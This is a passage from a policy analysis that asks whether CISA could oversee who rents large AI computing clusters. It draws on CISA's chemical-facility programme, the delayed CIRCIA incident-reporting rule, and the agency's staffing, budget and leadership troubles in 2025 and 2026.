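Some companies never filled in the survey. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The company had told a state agency that it stored large amounts of ammonium nitrate, but it had never told DHS, and DHS had not found out independently. CFATS was meant to prevent terrorism and might not have prevented this explosion. But the case shows that a regulator that waits for companies to identify themselves can overlook a dangerous one, even when another part of government has the relevant facts.

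By 2023 CFATS was working routinely. It covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, and CISA has said it carried out around 160 inspections a month, enough to visit each site about once every 20 months. Inspectors found at least one security gap in more than a third of inspections. This is reasonable evidence that CISA can run an inspection programme once it has trained staff and settled procedures. But CFATS took most of a decade to reach that point, and a new regulator of AI computing power would probably not have that long.

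### Checking workers against the watchlist

High-risk sites had to check the background of anyone with access to their sensitive areas. They could verify a worker's identity, criminal record and right to work themselves, but they could not see the government's terrorist watchlist. They therefore sent names to DHS, which checked them against the list and rechecked them as it changed. This part of the programme was also slow to start, as DHS began it at the two highest tiers in late 2015 and extended it to the other two only in 2019.

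According to CISA, sites were submitting about 9,000 new names a month by 2023, and the checks found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism over the life of the programme. Such a tiny share could mean that the checks deterred others from applying, or that few terrorists wanted jobs at chemical plants.

DHS did not routinely tell a site when a name matched. It left the next step to law enforcement, so that an employer would not alert a suspect or dismiss someone over a mistaken match. An overseer of cloud customers could use the same arrangement, with providers submitting names and the government not disclosing its lists or whom it suspects. This would avoid the problem with CISA's subpoena, which requires the agency to notify the person it has identified.

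But comparing names with a list is the easier part of customer verification. Under CFATS, CISA checked named individuals who came to work in person. The customers that matter most for AI are companies, and a company that wanted to evade the rules would rent through a subsidiary that was on no list. An overseer would have to find out who controlled the subsidiary before it had a useful name to check, and CFATS gave CISA little practice at that.

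### Chemical plants and data centres

An inspector at a chemical plant can count the tanks, test the locks and ask a guard what happens when an alarm goes off. An inspector could also count the chips at a data centre and look at how they are connected, which would help check whether a provider had reported its capacity honestly. The inspector would learn much less about who was using the chips, since customers connect from elsewhere. The useful evidence about customers would be in contracts, bills, login records and company registers, so many of the inspectors would need to be auditors and investigators rather than specialists in physical security.

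Chemical companies and compute providers also have different incentives. A chemical company doesn't want its plant attacked, even if it may resent the cost of a fence. A compute provider earns money from a customer it ought to refuse, and may lose nothing if that customer misuses the chips. CFATS inspectors mostly dealt with companies that had done too little, but an overseer of cloud customers would also have to look for providers that preferred not to know what their customers were doing.

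In other ways the cloud would be easier to oversee. CISA had thousands of chemical sites to visit, while only a handful of companies rent out very large clusters. Officials could get to know each company well and would be unlikely to miss one. The cloud equivalent of the Texas depot is more likely to be a small reseller that buys capacity from a large provider and rents it out without telling anyone.

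Mitch and colleagues studied the chemical industry's rules, among others, but when they sketched a government regulator for the security of AI developers, they put it in a new institute within the Commerce Department rather than in CISA. Their regulator would protect AI models from theft and misuse, which is closer to CISA's usual work than verifying customers is.

### How the programme ended

Like the 2015 information-sharing law, CFATS had an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul, who later held up a long extension of the 2015 law, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. He argued that Congress should first examine whether CFATS duplicated other rules. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

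CISA immediately lost the power to make sites report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit inspectors. It also stopped checking workers' names against the watchlist. It could still offer chemical companies advice and visits through the voluntary ChemLock programme, but a company could dismiss its guards without breaking any CISA rule.

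## The incident-reporting rule and CISA's ability to write regulation

CISA inherited the chemical-plant rules from the office it replaced, so the first major regulation it has had to write from scratch is the one that implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but only once a final rule takes effect. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, companies are still waiting for that rule. An overseer of cloud customers would have to write rules and keep revising them as AI changed, and CIRCIA is the best evidence of how long CISA might take.

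### What companies would have to report

Under the U.S. Code, a company must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. A company that pays hackers a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to report. After reporting, a company must send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

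Congress left most of the detail to CISA, which published its draft, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. Under the draft, a company would report which systems were affected, how the attackers got in, what defences it had and what information the attackers reached. It would also submit a sample of any malicious software it had found and anything it knew about the attackers' identity. It would have to keep its evidence, including logs and messages exchanged with the attackers, for at least two years after its last report.

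The draft does not make companies create records they don't already have, but a customer verification rule would have to, because its main purpose is to make providers collect and check facts they might otherwise never ask for.

### Who would be covered

The draft rule covers any organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeds the Small Business Administration's small-business limit for its industry. It also covers smaller organisations that meet a sector-specific test, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. The test for chemical plants refers to sites regulated under CFATS, although that programme had lapsed eight months before CISA published the draft.

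CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would send it 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. If reporting had begun in 2026, that would be about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. CISA put the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which companies would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. The largest cost to industry is the time that all covered companies, including those that never suffer an attack, would spend learning what the rule requires. A rule for a handful of compute providers would largely avoid that cost.

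The rule has no separate test for cloud providers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be covered because they are far above any small-business limit. A smaller provider would be covered if it knowingly supplied information technology to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. It would also be covered if it had developed, and still sold or maintained, software with privileged access to computers or networks. A provider covered because of its federal business would have to report every substantial incident, including those that affected only private customers.

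CISA considered adding a test for cloud providers that build open-source software into their own products. It left the test out of the draft but asked the public whether the final rule should include one.

A small reseller of AI computing power could still fall outside the rule if it had no federal customers and didn't write the kind of software CISA describes. The rule would probably cover AI developers that sell to federal agencies and require them to tell CISA if someone stole one of their models.

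### When an attack comes through a cloud provider

Suppose hackers break into a cloud provider and use their access to read a hospital's files. Under the draft rule, the provider would have to report the break-in if it suffered a substantial loss or disruption. The hospital would have to report even if it suffered neither. An organisation would normally report only a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on safety, or a disruption to its business. But if attackers reach it through a compromised cloud provider or supplier, it would have to report any unauthorised access to its systems or private information.

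CISA reasons that an incident at one technology company can spread to thousands of others. Reports from several customers could also help CISA trace an attack to a provider that had not yet noticed or admitted a problem.

The rule might have made a difference in the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, when Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it was surer of the facts. Microsoft would have had 72 hours to report after it reasonably believed a reportable incident had occurred. The State and Commerce Departments would not have reported under CIRCIA, because federal agencies already report incidents to CISA under an older law.

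CISA would not necessarily learn from a provider's report which customers were affected. CIRCIA leaves the Stored Communications Act in force, so a provider still can't disclose customer information that the Act protects.

CIRCIA also does little about hackers who rent servers. If a hacker pays for a server and uses it to attack a water utility, the provider has no incident to report because nobody has broken into its systems. The utility might have to report the attack and include the server's IP address, which would give CISA a lead. But a Chinese-owned company that rents 800 H100s through a subsidiary without attacking anyone would not appear in any CIRCIA report.

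### How CISA would enforce the rule

If CISA suspected from a news story or its own analysis that a company had hidden an incident, its director could send the company a request for information. The draft rule requires the request to summarise the facts behind the suspicion, and the company can't appeal against the request.

If the company has not replied adequately after 72 hours, the director alone may issue a subpoena. It goes to the company under suspicion, unlike CISA's 2021 subpoenas, which go to internet providers. The company would have seven days to ask the director to withdraw it. If the company still refused to comply, the director could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal court. The court could punish further refusal as contempt.

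If a case might justify barring a company from federal contracts, the draft also requires the director to refer it to the DHS official who handles such bans. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report or a reply commits a crime. State and local governments would have to report but would not face requests or subpoenas.

CISA could not fine a company for reporting late or not at all, although Easterly had asked Congress for that power in 2021. A company that waits for a subpoena and then obeys it mostly just hands over the report it already owed, and CISA has to learn of the incident from another source before it can ask about it. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, therefore seems to overstate the law's effect when he says it will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority" (Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

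### What officials could do with a report

CISA must share each report with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate a company using information obtained solely from the company's report to CISA, though an agency can act on the same facts if it learns them another way. The ban does not apply to an agency that lets companies meet its reporting requirements by reporting to CISA, and agencies may use reports to help write cybersecurity rules. Reports are also exempt from public-records laws, and under the draft nobody could use them as evidence in court.

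A company that missed the deadline could still get the protection given to a report by answering CISA's request for information. An answer to a subpoena doesn't have that protection, and the director may give the subpoenaed facts to the Attorney General or the relevant regulator if they might justify a prosecution or a regulatory penalty. A company's lawyers may worry more about losing this protection than about the subpoena itself.

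An overseer of cloud customers could use a similar arrangement for honest mistakes. A provider that discovered it had rented chips to a barred company could be protected if it came forward or answered the first inquiry, and lose that protection if the overseer had to compel an answer. But the general ban on using reports to regulate would defeat the purpose of customer verification, since officials would collect the records partly to enforce the rules. Congress would therefore have to write separate terms for customer records, and CISA could not simply add them to the CIRCIA rule.

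### How the rule fell behind

President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. The SolarWinds breach and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, had worried Congress. The law gave CISA 24 months to publish a proposed rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA held listening sessions in autumn 2022 and asked for written comments before drafting the rule.

CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, 20 days late. It filled 133 pages of the Federal Register, and the public initially had until 3 June to respond. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many of the comments asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, require less of them and align the rule more closely with other federal reporting requirements.

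CISA had until 4 October 2025, 18 months, to issue the final rule. It missed that deadline and then a target of May 2026. During 2026 it held town halls on the rule, which partly addressed Schwartz's complaint that CISA had allowed almost no conversation with industry while drafting it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to scheduling problems caused by a DHS shutdown.

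In July the federal regulatory agenda gave September as the new target for the final rule, according to Edwards's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the final draft on 1 October to OMB, the White House office that reviews major regulations before agencies publish them. The rule was still listed as pending there on 10 November, and CISA does not appear to have published it by early December, about nine weeks after the review began. OMB has cleared many final rules in a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

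In the meantime, companies report to CISA only if they choose to. In November the agency released a better version of its voluntary web form, which takes an estimated 30 minutes to complete, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). CISA did not say whether companies would use the same form under the final rule.

### The disputes over scope and duplicate reports

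Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that CIRCIA was the broadest cyber reporting mandate the federal government had ever proposed. CISA chose much of that breadth. Congress told the agency to consider how much harm an attack on an organisation could cause, how likely hackers were to target it, and whether an attack could disrupt other critical infrastructure. CISA then proposed to cover nearly every larger organisation in 16 sectors.

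CISA defended the size test by saying that larger organisations are more likely to have security staff and can respond to an attack and report it at the same time. For technology companies, it argued that it needed reports from a broad range of firms to see which weaknesses hackers were using and warn others early. This is convincing for a cloud provider with thousands of customers, but less so for a company that is covered only because of its size and whose failure would affect few others.

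Strong evidence supports the complaint about duplication. By CISA's count, more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents were already in effect when it published the proposal. The roughly 72,000 defence contractors, the largest group covered by a sector test, already report to the Pentagon. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Participants raised this problem at CISA's town halls and at a GAO panel, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

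CISA would reduce duplicate reporting by signing agreements with other agencies. A company that had reported to one of them would not have to report again to CISA if that agency required much the same information on a similar timetable and could pass it on in time. CISA would decide what counted as similar enough and could end an agreement at any time. The company would be responsible for checking that an agreement applied to it.

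These agreements would help only where the other agency's rule already resembled CISA's. CIRCIA does not let CISA change or override other agencies' rules, so where the requirements differed, a company would still have to report twice. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text was not public, so companies could not check how far CISA had changed the proposal.

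A rule on compute customers would cause much less argument about scope, since few companies rent out very large clusters, but duplication would still be a problem. Data centres already have to investigate some customers because of BIS's November 2026 rule, and Commerce's unfinished identification rule would add another set of checks. If CISA wrote a third rule, providers would reasonably ask why they had to establish the same customer's ownership for two parts of the government.

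### A compute rule at the same pace

CISA took about 54½ months from the signing of CIRCIA to reach the White House review. Congress had allowed 42 months for the whole process, including the review.

| Stage | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Law to proposed rule | 24 months | Just under 25 months |
| Proposed rule to final rule | 18 months | Just under 30 months to reach the White House |
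| Total | 42 months | About 54½ months, with the review still to come |

Nearly all the delay came after CISA proposed the rule. The agency met its first deadline almost exactly, which suggests that it can research and draft a long regulation, but it had much more trouble turning the contested draft into a final decision.

If Congress passed a law on compute customers in mid-January 2027 and CISA worked at the same pace as on the CIRCIA rule, a final draft would reach the White House around the end of July 2031. Even if CISA kept to the 42 months that CIRCIA allowed, the rule would not be finished until July 2030. Providers would then need time to set up their checks.

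If the computing power behind leading models kept doubling every six to 12 months, the rate Egan and Heim reported, it would grow roughly 20- to 500-fold over those 54½ months. A threshold that Congress set in January 2027 to catch only the largest customers could cover many ordinary ones by the time CISA finished the rule. If Congress left the threshold to CISA, the agency could choose a current figure at that point, but it would soon have to change it. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish a proposal and take comments every time it amends the rule, and a compute law on the same model would make each new threshold slow to adopt too.

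### Whether Commerce is faster

One slow rule is thin evidence about an agency, and Commerce has a slow one of its own.

| Rule | Starting point | Proposal | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (CISA) | Law of March 2022 | April 2024, after almost 25 months | Sent to the White House in October 2026, after 54½ months |
| Customer identification (Commerce) | Order of January 2021 | January 2024, after 36 months | Unfinished in May 2026, after 64 months |
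| Remote access to AI chips (BIS) | Existing export-control powers | None | In force in November 2026, within days of its release |

The identification rule is the closest precedent for what an overseer of compute customers would write. Commerce took a year longer to propose it than CISA took to propose the CIRCIA rule, even though the identification rule concerned only one industry. A narrow subject therefore doesn't guarantee speed, especially when the industry resists.

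BIS moved quickly in November because export-control law let it put the rule into force before taking comments. CISA could not have done that with CIRCIA, since Congress ordered it to publish a proposal. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council also backed the BIS rule.

The comparison makes BIS look faster than it was, because it counts from the day BIS released its rule but counts the other two from the law or order that called for them. The rental loophole had already been open for years when BIS released the rule. BIS can act within days once the government has decided what it wants, but reaching that decision can take much longer.

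Skipping the comment period also has a drawback, because comments might have cleared up the confusion over which data centres the November rule covers before it took effect.

Congress could give CISA a similar shortcut, as it gave DHS for chemical plants. The 2006 law behind CFATS told DHS to issue interim rules within six months, and DHS published them in April 2007. A compute law like that could produce a rule in 2027. But if CISA lacked the staff and procedures to review providers' programmes, providers might wait years for those reviews, as chemical sites did.

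### Who was responsible for the delay

Congress's deadlines gave CISA 42 of the 54½ months. CISA could have finished sooner, but agencies seldom finish a disputed rule early, so the delay that needs explaining is about a year.

The size of the task must explain some of the delay. CISA had to consider comments from industries as different as hospitals, railways and banks, and work out how its rule fitted with dozens of others. A rule on compute customers would be much smaller. But CISA made its own task harder by proposing such wide coverage. It might have finished sooner if it had limited its first rule to the largest and most critical companies.

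Politics probably explains some of the delay too. A new administration took office in January 2025, less than nine months before the deadline, and had to decide whether it wanted its predecessor's proposed rule. The DHS shutdown later disrupted the work, but it can't explain why the rule was unfinished in October 2025. The OMB review can't explain the delay either, because the 54½ months end on the day the review began.

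CISA was also short of staff. Geller reported that in September 2026 it was still trying to fill hundreds of vacancies while it finished the rule. Nobody outside the government can say how many of the 12 months of delay the shortage caused, and CISA has not published an account that would show this.

The record gives only a weak reason to prefer Commerce over CISA for writing ordinary regulations, since Commerce's own identification rule has taken longer than CISA's incident-reporting rule. BIS has a strong advantage for any rule Commerce can write as an export control. That advantage would not extend to checks on American customers who rent chips inside the United States, because nothing is exported. To check those customers, either agency would probably need a new law, and how quickly it could write a rule would depend heavily on whether Congress let it issue an interim rule first.

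## Staff, budget and leadership since 2025

The staff shortage that may have slowed the incident-reporting rule dates mainly from the first half of 2025, when almost a third of CISA's employees left. Overseeing cloud customers would take far fewer people than CISA lost. But CISA would have to recruit specialists when it has just pushed out many of its own, and keep them through cases that could last years.

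### How many people CISA has

CISA had about 3,400 employees when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026), or about 3,300 according to MeriTalk. It had money for roughly 3,732 positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), so at least 300 or so were probably vacant before the cuts began.

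In April 2025 the administration was planning to remove about 1,300 people from CISA, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). The article's source described this as about half the full-time staff and 40% of the contractors. These figures are inconsistent, because half of CISA's 3,400 employees is 1,700 before counting any contractors. The plan was still changing at the time, and fewer people left than it called for. About 1,000 employees had left by early June, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). That count excludes contractors, many of whom also stopped working for CISA after their contracts were abruptly canceled.

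| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,300 to 3,400 | Employees |
| April 2025 | About 1,300 | Employees and contractors the administration planned to remove |
| June 2025 | About 1,000 | Employees who had left |
| Early 2026, before the DHS shutdown | About 2,400 | Employees |
| June 2026 | About 2,200 | Employees |
| June 2026 | 2,800 | Employees the DHS secretary wants |
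| September 2026 | About 250 | Recruits waiting for security clearances |

Hiring has been slow. Acting director Nick Andersen said in March 2026 that CISA wanted to hire about 300 people. Six months later, it had chosen about 250 recruits, who could not start until they received their clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). If they all start and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 2,450 employees, 350 fewer than DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin's target and about 950 fewer than it had in January 2025.

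According to Representative James Walkinshaw, the Virginia Democrat who questioned him, Mullin could not tell a House hearing in November how many fully onboarded employees CISA had (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026). Mullin's earlier figures were inconsistent. In late June he called CISA "about half-staffed", although 2,200 people is nearly four-fifths of the 2,800 he wanted.

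### How people left, and which teams lost most

Most of the departures that have been counted came through a DHS programme that offered early retirement and, in some cases, a buyout of up to $25,000. More than 600 people left CISA in that round, and two of Geller's sources put the number closer to 700. CISA also laid off probationary employees, who have weaker job protection. Those laid off included members of its red teams, which carry out practice attacks to find weaknesses (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a hearing that DHS had also reassigned some cybersecurity staff (The Record, *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*).

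Buyouts give an employer limited control over who leaves, and people with good offers elsewhere have the most reason to accept. Those who left CISA included many senior and mid-level career officials.

CISA does not appear to have published its losses by team, so the best guide is what the administration planned to cut. Its targets in April 2025 included the National Risk Management Center, which studies how a failure in one industry could spread to others, and the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which coordinates CISA's work with companies and other agencies. The administration planned to shrink the threat-hunting team but keep it.

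President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, goes further and would close the Stakeholder Engagement Division, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The team that supports CISA's eight sectors, including information technology, would move elsewhere in CISA with an extra $6.6 million. This team is the part of the division that matters most to cloud companies, so they would keep a point of contact.

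The risk center would face deeper cuts. Its simulation group, which models risks that cross industries, including those from new technologies, would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget. Another group, which does strategic analysis, would lose more than half of its $64 million. These analysts would be natural people to ask about changes in the market for AI computing power. CISA's regional operations, whose offices warn owners of vulnerable devices, would lose $42 million and 71 field advisers, though the request adds 53 coordinators for states and territories.

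The request would also eliminate the chemical inspection programme and its 223 positions, though it is unclear how many are still filled. The proposal is understandable because the programme's legal authority has lapsed. But if CISA became a regulator again, it would most want inspectors and case managers who have reviewed companies' compliance.

Nobody outside CISA seems to know how many of its rule writers or AI specialists have left. In September 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill that would require the agency to assess its whole workforce, including whether it can deal with risks from AI (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

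### Requests and what Congress provided

Congress has cut CISA's budget by less than the president asked.

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $3 billion (Biden) | About $2.9 billion |
| 2026 | Nearly $500 million below the 2025 level | $2.6 billion |
| 2027 | $2.49 billion | Undecided in early December 2026 |

The 2026 figure comes from a January bill described in Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Congress passed the DHS bill on 30 April, after removing money for the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and presumably left CISA's share unchanged. The January agreement included $20 million for hiring into critical positions. In a statement accompanying the bill, lawmakers also told CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its "statutory missions", according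 to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). Overseeing cloud customers is not one of those missions, so the instruction would not protect a team doing that work unless Congress wrote the duty into law.

Press reports put the cut in the 2027 request at either $707 million or about $386 million. The larger number is for programmes the administration wants to shrink or end, and the smaller one is what remains after adjustments and transfers, judging by figures from AFCEA, a defence and technology association. Even the smaller number overstates the cut from current funding. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) explains that the administration published the request 27 days before Congress settled the 2026 budget, so it measured the cut against temporary funding at the old, higher rate. Compared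 with the $2.6 billion Congress then provided, CISA would lose about $110 million.

The request would also eliminate 867 positions, 301 of them already vacant, leaving 2,865. That is more than the 2,800 people Mullin wants and far more than CISA employs, though critics contrast the cut with his plan to hire. The conflict with his plan is over pay, because the request would fund only 2,528 full-time equivalents (one equivalent is one person working full time for a year), about 270 short of his target. Russell Vought, who runs OMB, the White House budget office, told a House hearing in June that he was willing to work on adding staff but that Mullin had not formally asked for more, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026).

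### The shutdown

From 14 February to 30 April 2026, DHS went without regular funding because Congress could not agree on immigration enforcement. The 76-day shutdown was the longest government shutdown in American history. CISA had about 2,400 employees before it and about 2,200 afterwards, a fall of roughly 8%. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reports that Mullin told Congress DHS as a whole lost about the same share of its staff over its recent shutdowns.

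The Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026) attributes a much bigger loss to the shutdown, based on Mullin's remark that CISA was "down 1,100 people". Losing that many during the shutdown would have left CISA with about 1,300 employees in May, but Mullin reported 2,200 in June. He was probably counting everyone who had left since January 2025.

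DHS is unusually exposed to shutdowns like this one because its spending bill is the only one of the 12 annual bills that funds a single department and nothing else. A dispute over immigration can therefore cut off DHS's money while other departments stay open. During a shutdown, providers would keep signing contracts for large clusters, while the officials who review them might be furloughed or working without pay.

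### Two years without a confirmed director

The Senate has not confirmed a CISA director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump nominated Sean Plankey, but Democratic Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon held up the nomination to make CISA release a document about security flaws in American telephone networks. The nomination met other obstacles too, and Plankey withdrew in April 2026. Acting director Madhu Gottumukkala lost the post in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Andersen replaced him.

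Andersen has won support from both parties. Garbarino praised his leadership, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, credited him with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". A former DHS chief information officer said morale had improved. But federal law normally limits an acting director to 210 days, and Andersen's time was running out in early November (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Officials were reportedly considering keeping him as the "senior official performing the duties of" the director. That might cause problems for a regulator. For example, only the director can issue a CIRCIA subpoena, so a company could challenge one signed by an official who is only performing the director's duties.

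On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at Palantir, a software and AI company that works closely with the administration. The nomination should let Andersen stay on while the Senate considers it. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised to find the gaps the cuts had left and report back, but did not commit to asking for more money. He declined to say who won the 2020 presidential election, and he denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021 (Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

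Wyden and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*. A hold is a senator's objection that prevents a quick vote. If the Senate adjourns without voting, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber (Matishak (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*).

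The vacancy also affects hiring. Mullin said in June that rebuilding CISA's workforce would take about 12 months, and possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a director. By that estimate, if the Senate confirmed one in early 2027, CISA would reach its target size in 2028. Leaders below the director have changed too. In June 2026, CISA's infrastructure security chief left for the White House cyber office, which led to a series of reassignments within the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*).

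### Hostility over elections

CISA's political trouble began in 2020, when its first director, Chris Krebs, publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been stolen and Trump fired him. Republicans also saw CISA's work with technology companies on false election information as censorship. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearances and ordered a review of all of CISA's work over the previous six years. Senator Rand Paul has said he wants to abolish the agency.

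The hostility may have made it harder to fill the director's job. A week before LoSapio's nomination, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Starks that White House staff had "no appetite" for mentioning CISA to the president. He also said that a confirmed director helps CISA win arguments with other agencies and the White House. An acting director would be in a weaker position in a dispute with Commerce over who should control access to AI chips.

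CISA would not be an independent regulator, because its director answers to the DHS secretary and the president. The official who runs BIS likewise answers to the commerce secretary and the president, so formal independence is no reason to choose Commerce. CISA's history sets it apart. Its staff have seen a president dismiss their director for a public statement about elections and pursue him again more than four years later, and they have seen DHS dismiss the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. CISA officials would have good reason to worry about the consequences of fining a compute provider with friends in the White House for renting chips to a barred company.

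The administration has also considered making the heads of CISA's regional offices political appointees, according to Temple-Raston and Smalley. If such appointees helped inspect data centres, companies might suspect that political connections affected the results.

### The argument about CISA's core mission

The administration says that CISA strayed into elections and online speech, and that it is returning the agency to cybersecurity. The cuts in the 2027 budget request target election security, misinformation and external engagement, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). Mullin argues that 2,800 people are enough if states do more of the work, helped by the money saved at CISA. He told the House in November that the agency had "not missed a mission". Vought, who said the administration had arrived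 with "major concerns" about CISA, now thinks the agency can be valuable under new management.

The details of the budget support this only in part. The request would add $66 million for tools that protect federal networks, which is core work. But the election security programme has 14 people, equal to less than 2% of the 867 positions CISA would lose. Larger cuts would fall on ordinary security services. CISA would do about 60% less penetration testing for infrastructure operators, perhaps 240 fewer tests, and would spend 75% less on sensors that detect intruders in their networks. CISA says it can spend less on sensors because the technology has improved. As of June, the administration had not proposed moving any of CISA's former money to the states.

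Most of the critics' evidence of harm is testimony. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that industry leaders and state officials told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA. Walkinshaw reports that a former acting director said the cuts had limited CISA's ability to support national security. Many of the complaints come from Democrats, but Mark Amodei, the Republican who chairs the House panel that writes the DHS budget, told Vought he didn't think anybody believed CISA had a robust and effective workforce. None of these critics has shown how many attacks CISA missed or how many requests for help it turned down.

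In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to examine how CISA's staff and contractors have changed over five years, what happened to its programmes as a result, what data it uses to plan its workforce, and whether its hiring fits its mission (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). GAO confirmed receiving the request but had not yet decided whether to do the study.

The administration's argument that CISA's core mission is defending networks may be a bigger obstacle to making CISA an overseer of cloud customers than the staff losses critics cite. CISA could rehire people within a few years. But if its core mission is defending networks, checking who owns a company that rents chips is outside that mission, and the administration would have to explain why it was giving CISA this new duty while taking others away.

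### How many people an overseer would need

FinCEN, which Egan and Heim use as a comparison, had funding for 350 staff in 2024. CISA lost more than three times that many people between January 2025 and June 2026. Mullin's 600 planned hires equal about 1.7 times FinCEN's funded staff, and the 250 recruits waiting in September equal about 70% of it.

A scheme for cloud compute could be much smaller. The estimate below is illustrative, and all its inputs are assumptions, including that each staff member works 45 weeks a year.

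| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Examining providers' checks | 10 large providers, two examiners each | 20 |
| Routine checks on customers' ownership | 200 customers a year, three weeks each | 13 |
| Investigating hidden ownership | 20 cases a year, six months each | 10 |
| Comparing orders and updating thresholds | One technical team | 10 |
| Rules, penalties and appeals | One legal team | 8 |
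| Secure record systems | One data team | 8 |
| Management | | 6 |
| Total | | 75 |

That is about a fifth of FinCEN's staff. FinCEN's $229 million budget comes to about $654,000 per employee. At that rate, the scheme would cost about $49 million a year, or 2% of CISA's 2026 budget.

The total depends mostly on the number of customers. With ten times as many customers and ten times as many cases of hidden ownership, the staff for customer checks and investigations would grow from 23 people to 233, bringing the total to 285. This could happen without any change in the law as training runs grow. AI tools could do some of the routine checks and reduce the number of staff needed, but someone would still have to defend the decisions in court.

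CISA could find 75 posts among the 600 Mullin wants to fill, but finding the right people would be harder. The technical team would need engineers who understand AI clusters, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. The investigators would need experience tracing owners through shell companies, which is more common at the Treasury or in banks. CISA is currently recruiting mostly for other work. Andersen's priorities are the operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and regional field staff.

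CISA has a fund for paying more to people with rare skills, but the 2027 budget request would cut it by $18 million and limit it to "mission-critical positions" that require unusual qualifications. A specialist in AI clusters might still qualify. Higher pay may not be enough to attract applicants, though, as former employees told CyberScoop that the administration's treatment of CISA's staff could put them off.

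A small team would also be vulnerable to departures. CISA as a whole could lose a third of its staff and still provide most of its services in some form, but if five of the overseer's ten technical staff left together, it might be unable to revise its thresholds for a year. Parts of CISA already depend heavily on individuals. David Stern, the person most responsible for its ransomware warning programme, was among those who left.

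## Which parts of the job CISA could be given

The estimate of 75 staff is for one agency doing all the work. CISA could instead take one part, such as collecting reports, and leave the rest to Commerce. Lawmakers, the White House and outside groups have proposed several new AI duties for CISA in recent years. None of the proposals described here would make CISA check compute providers' customers, though some would give it powers or information that an overseer could use.

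### An AI sector with CISA in the lead

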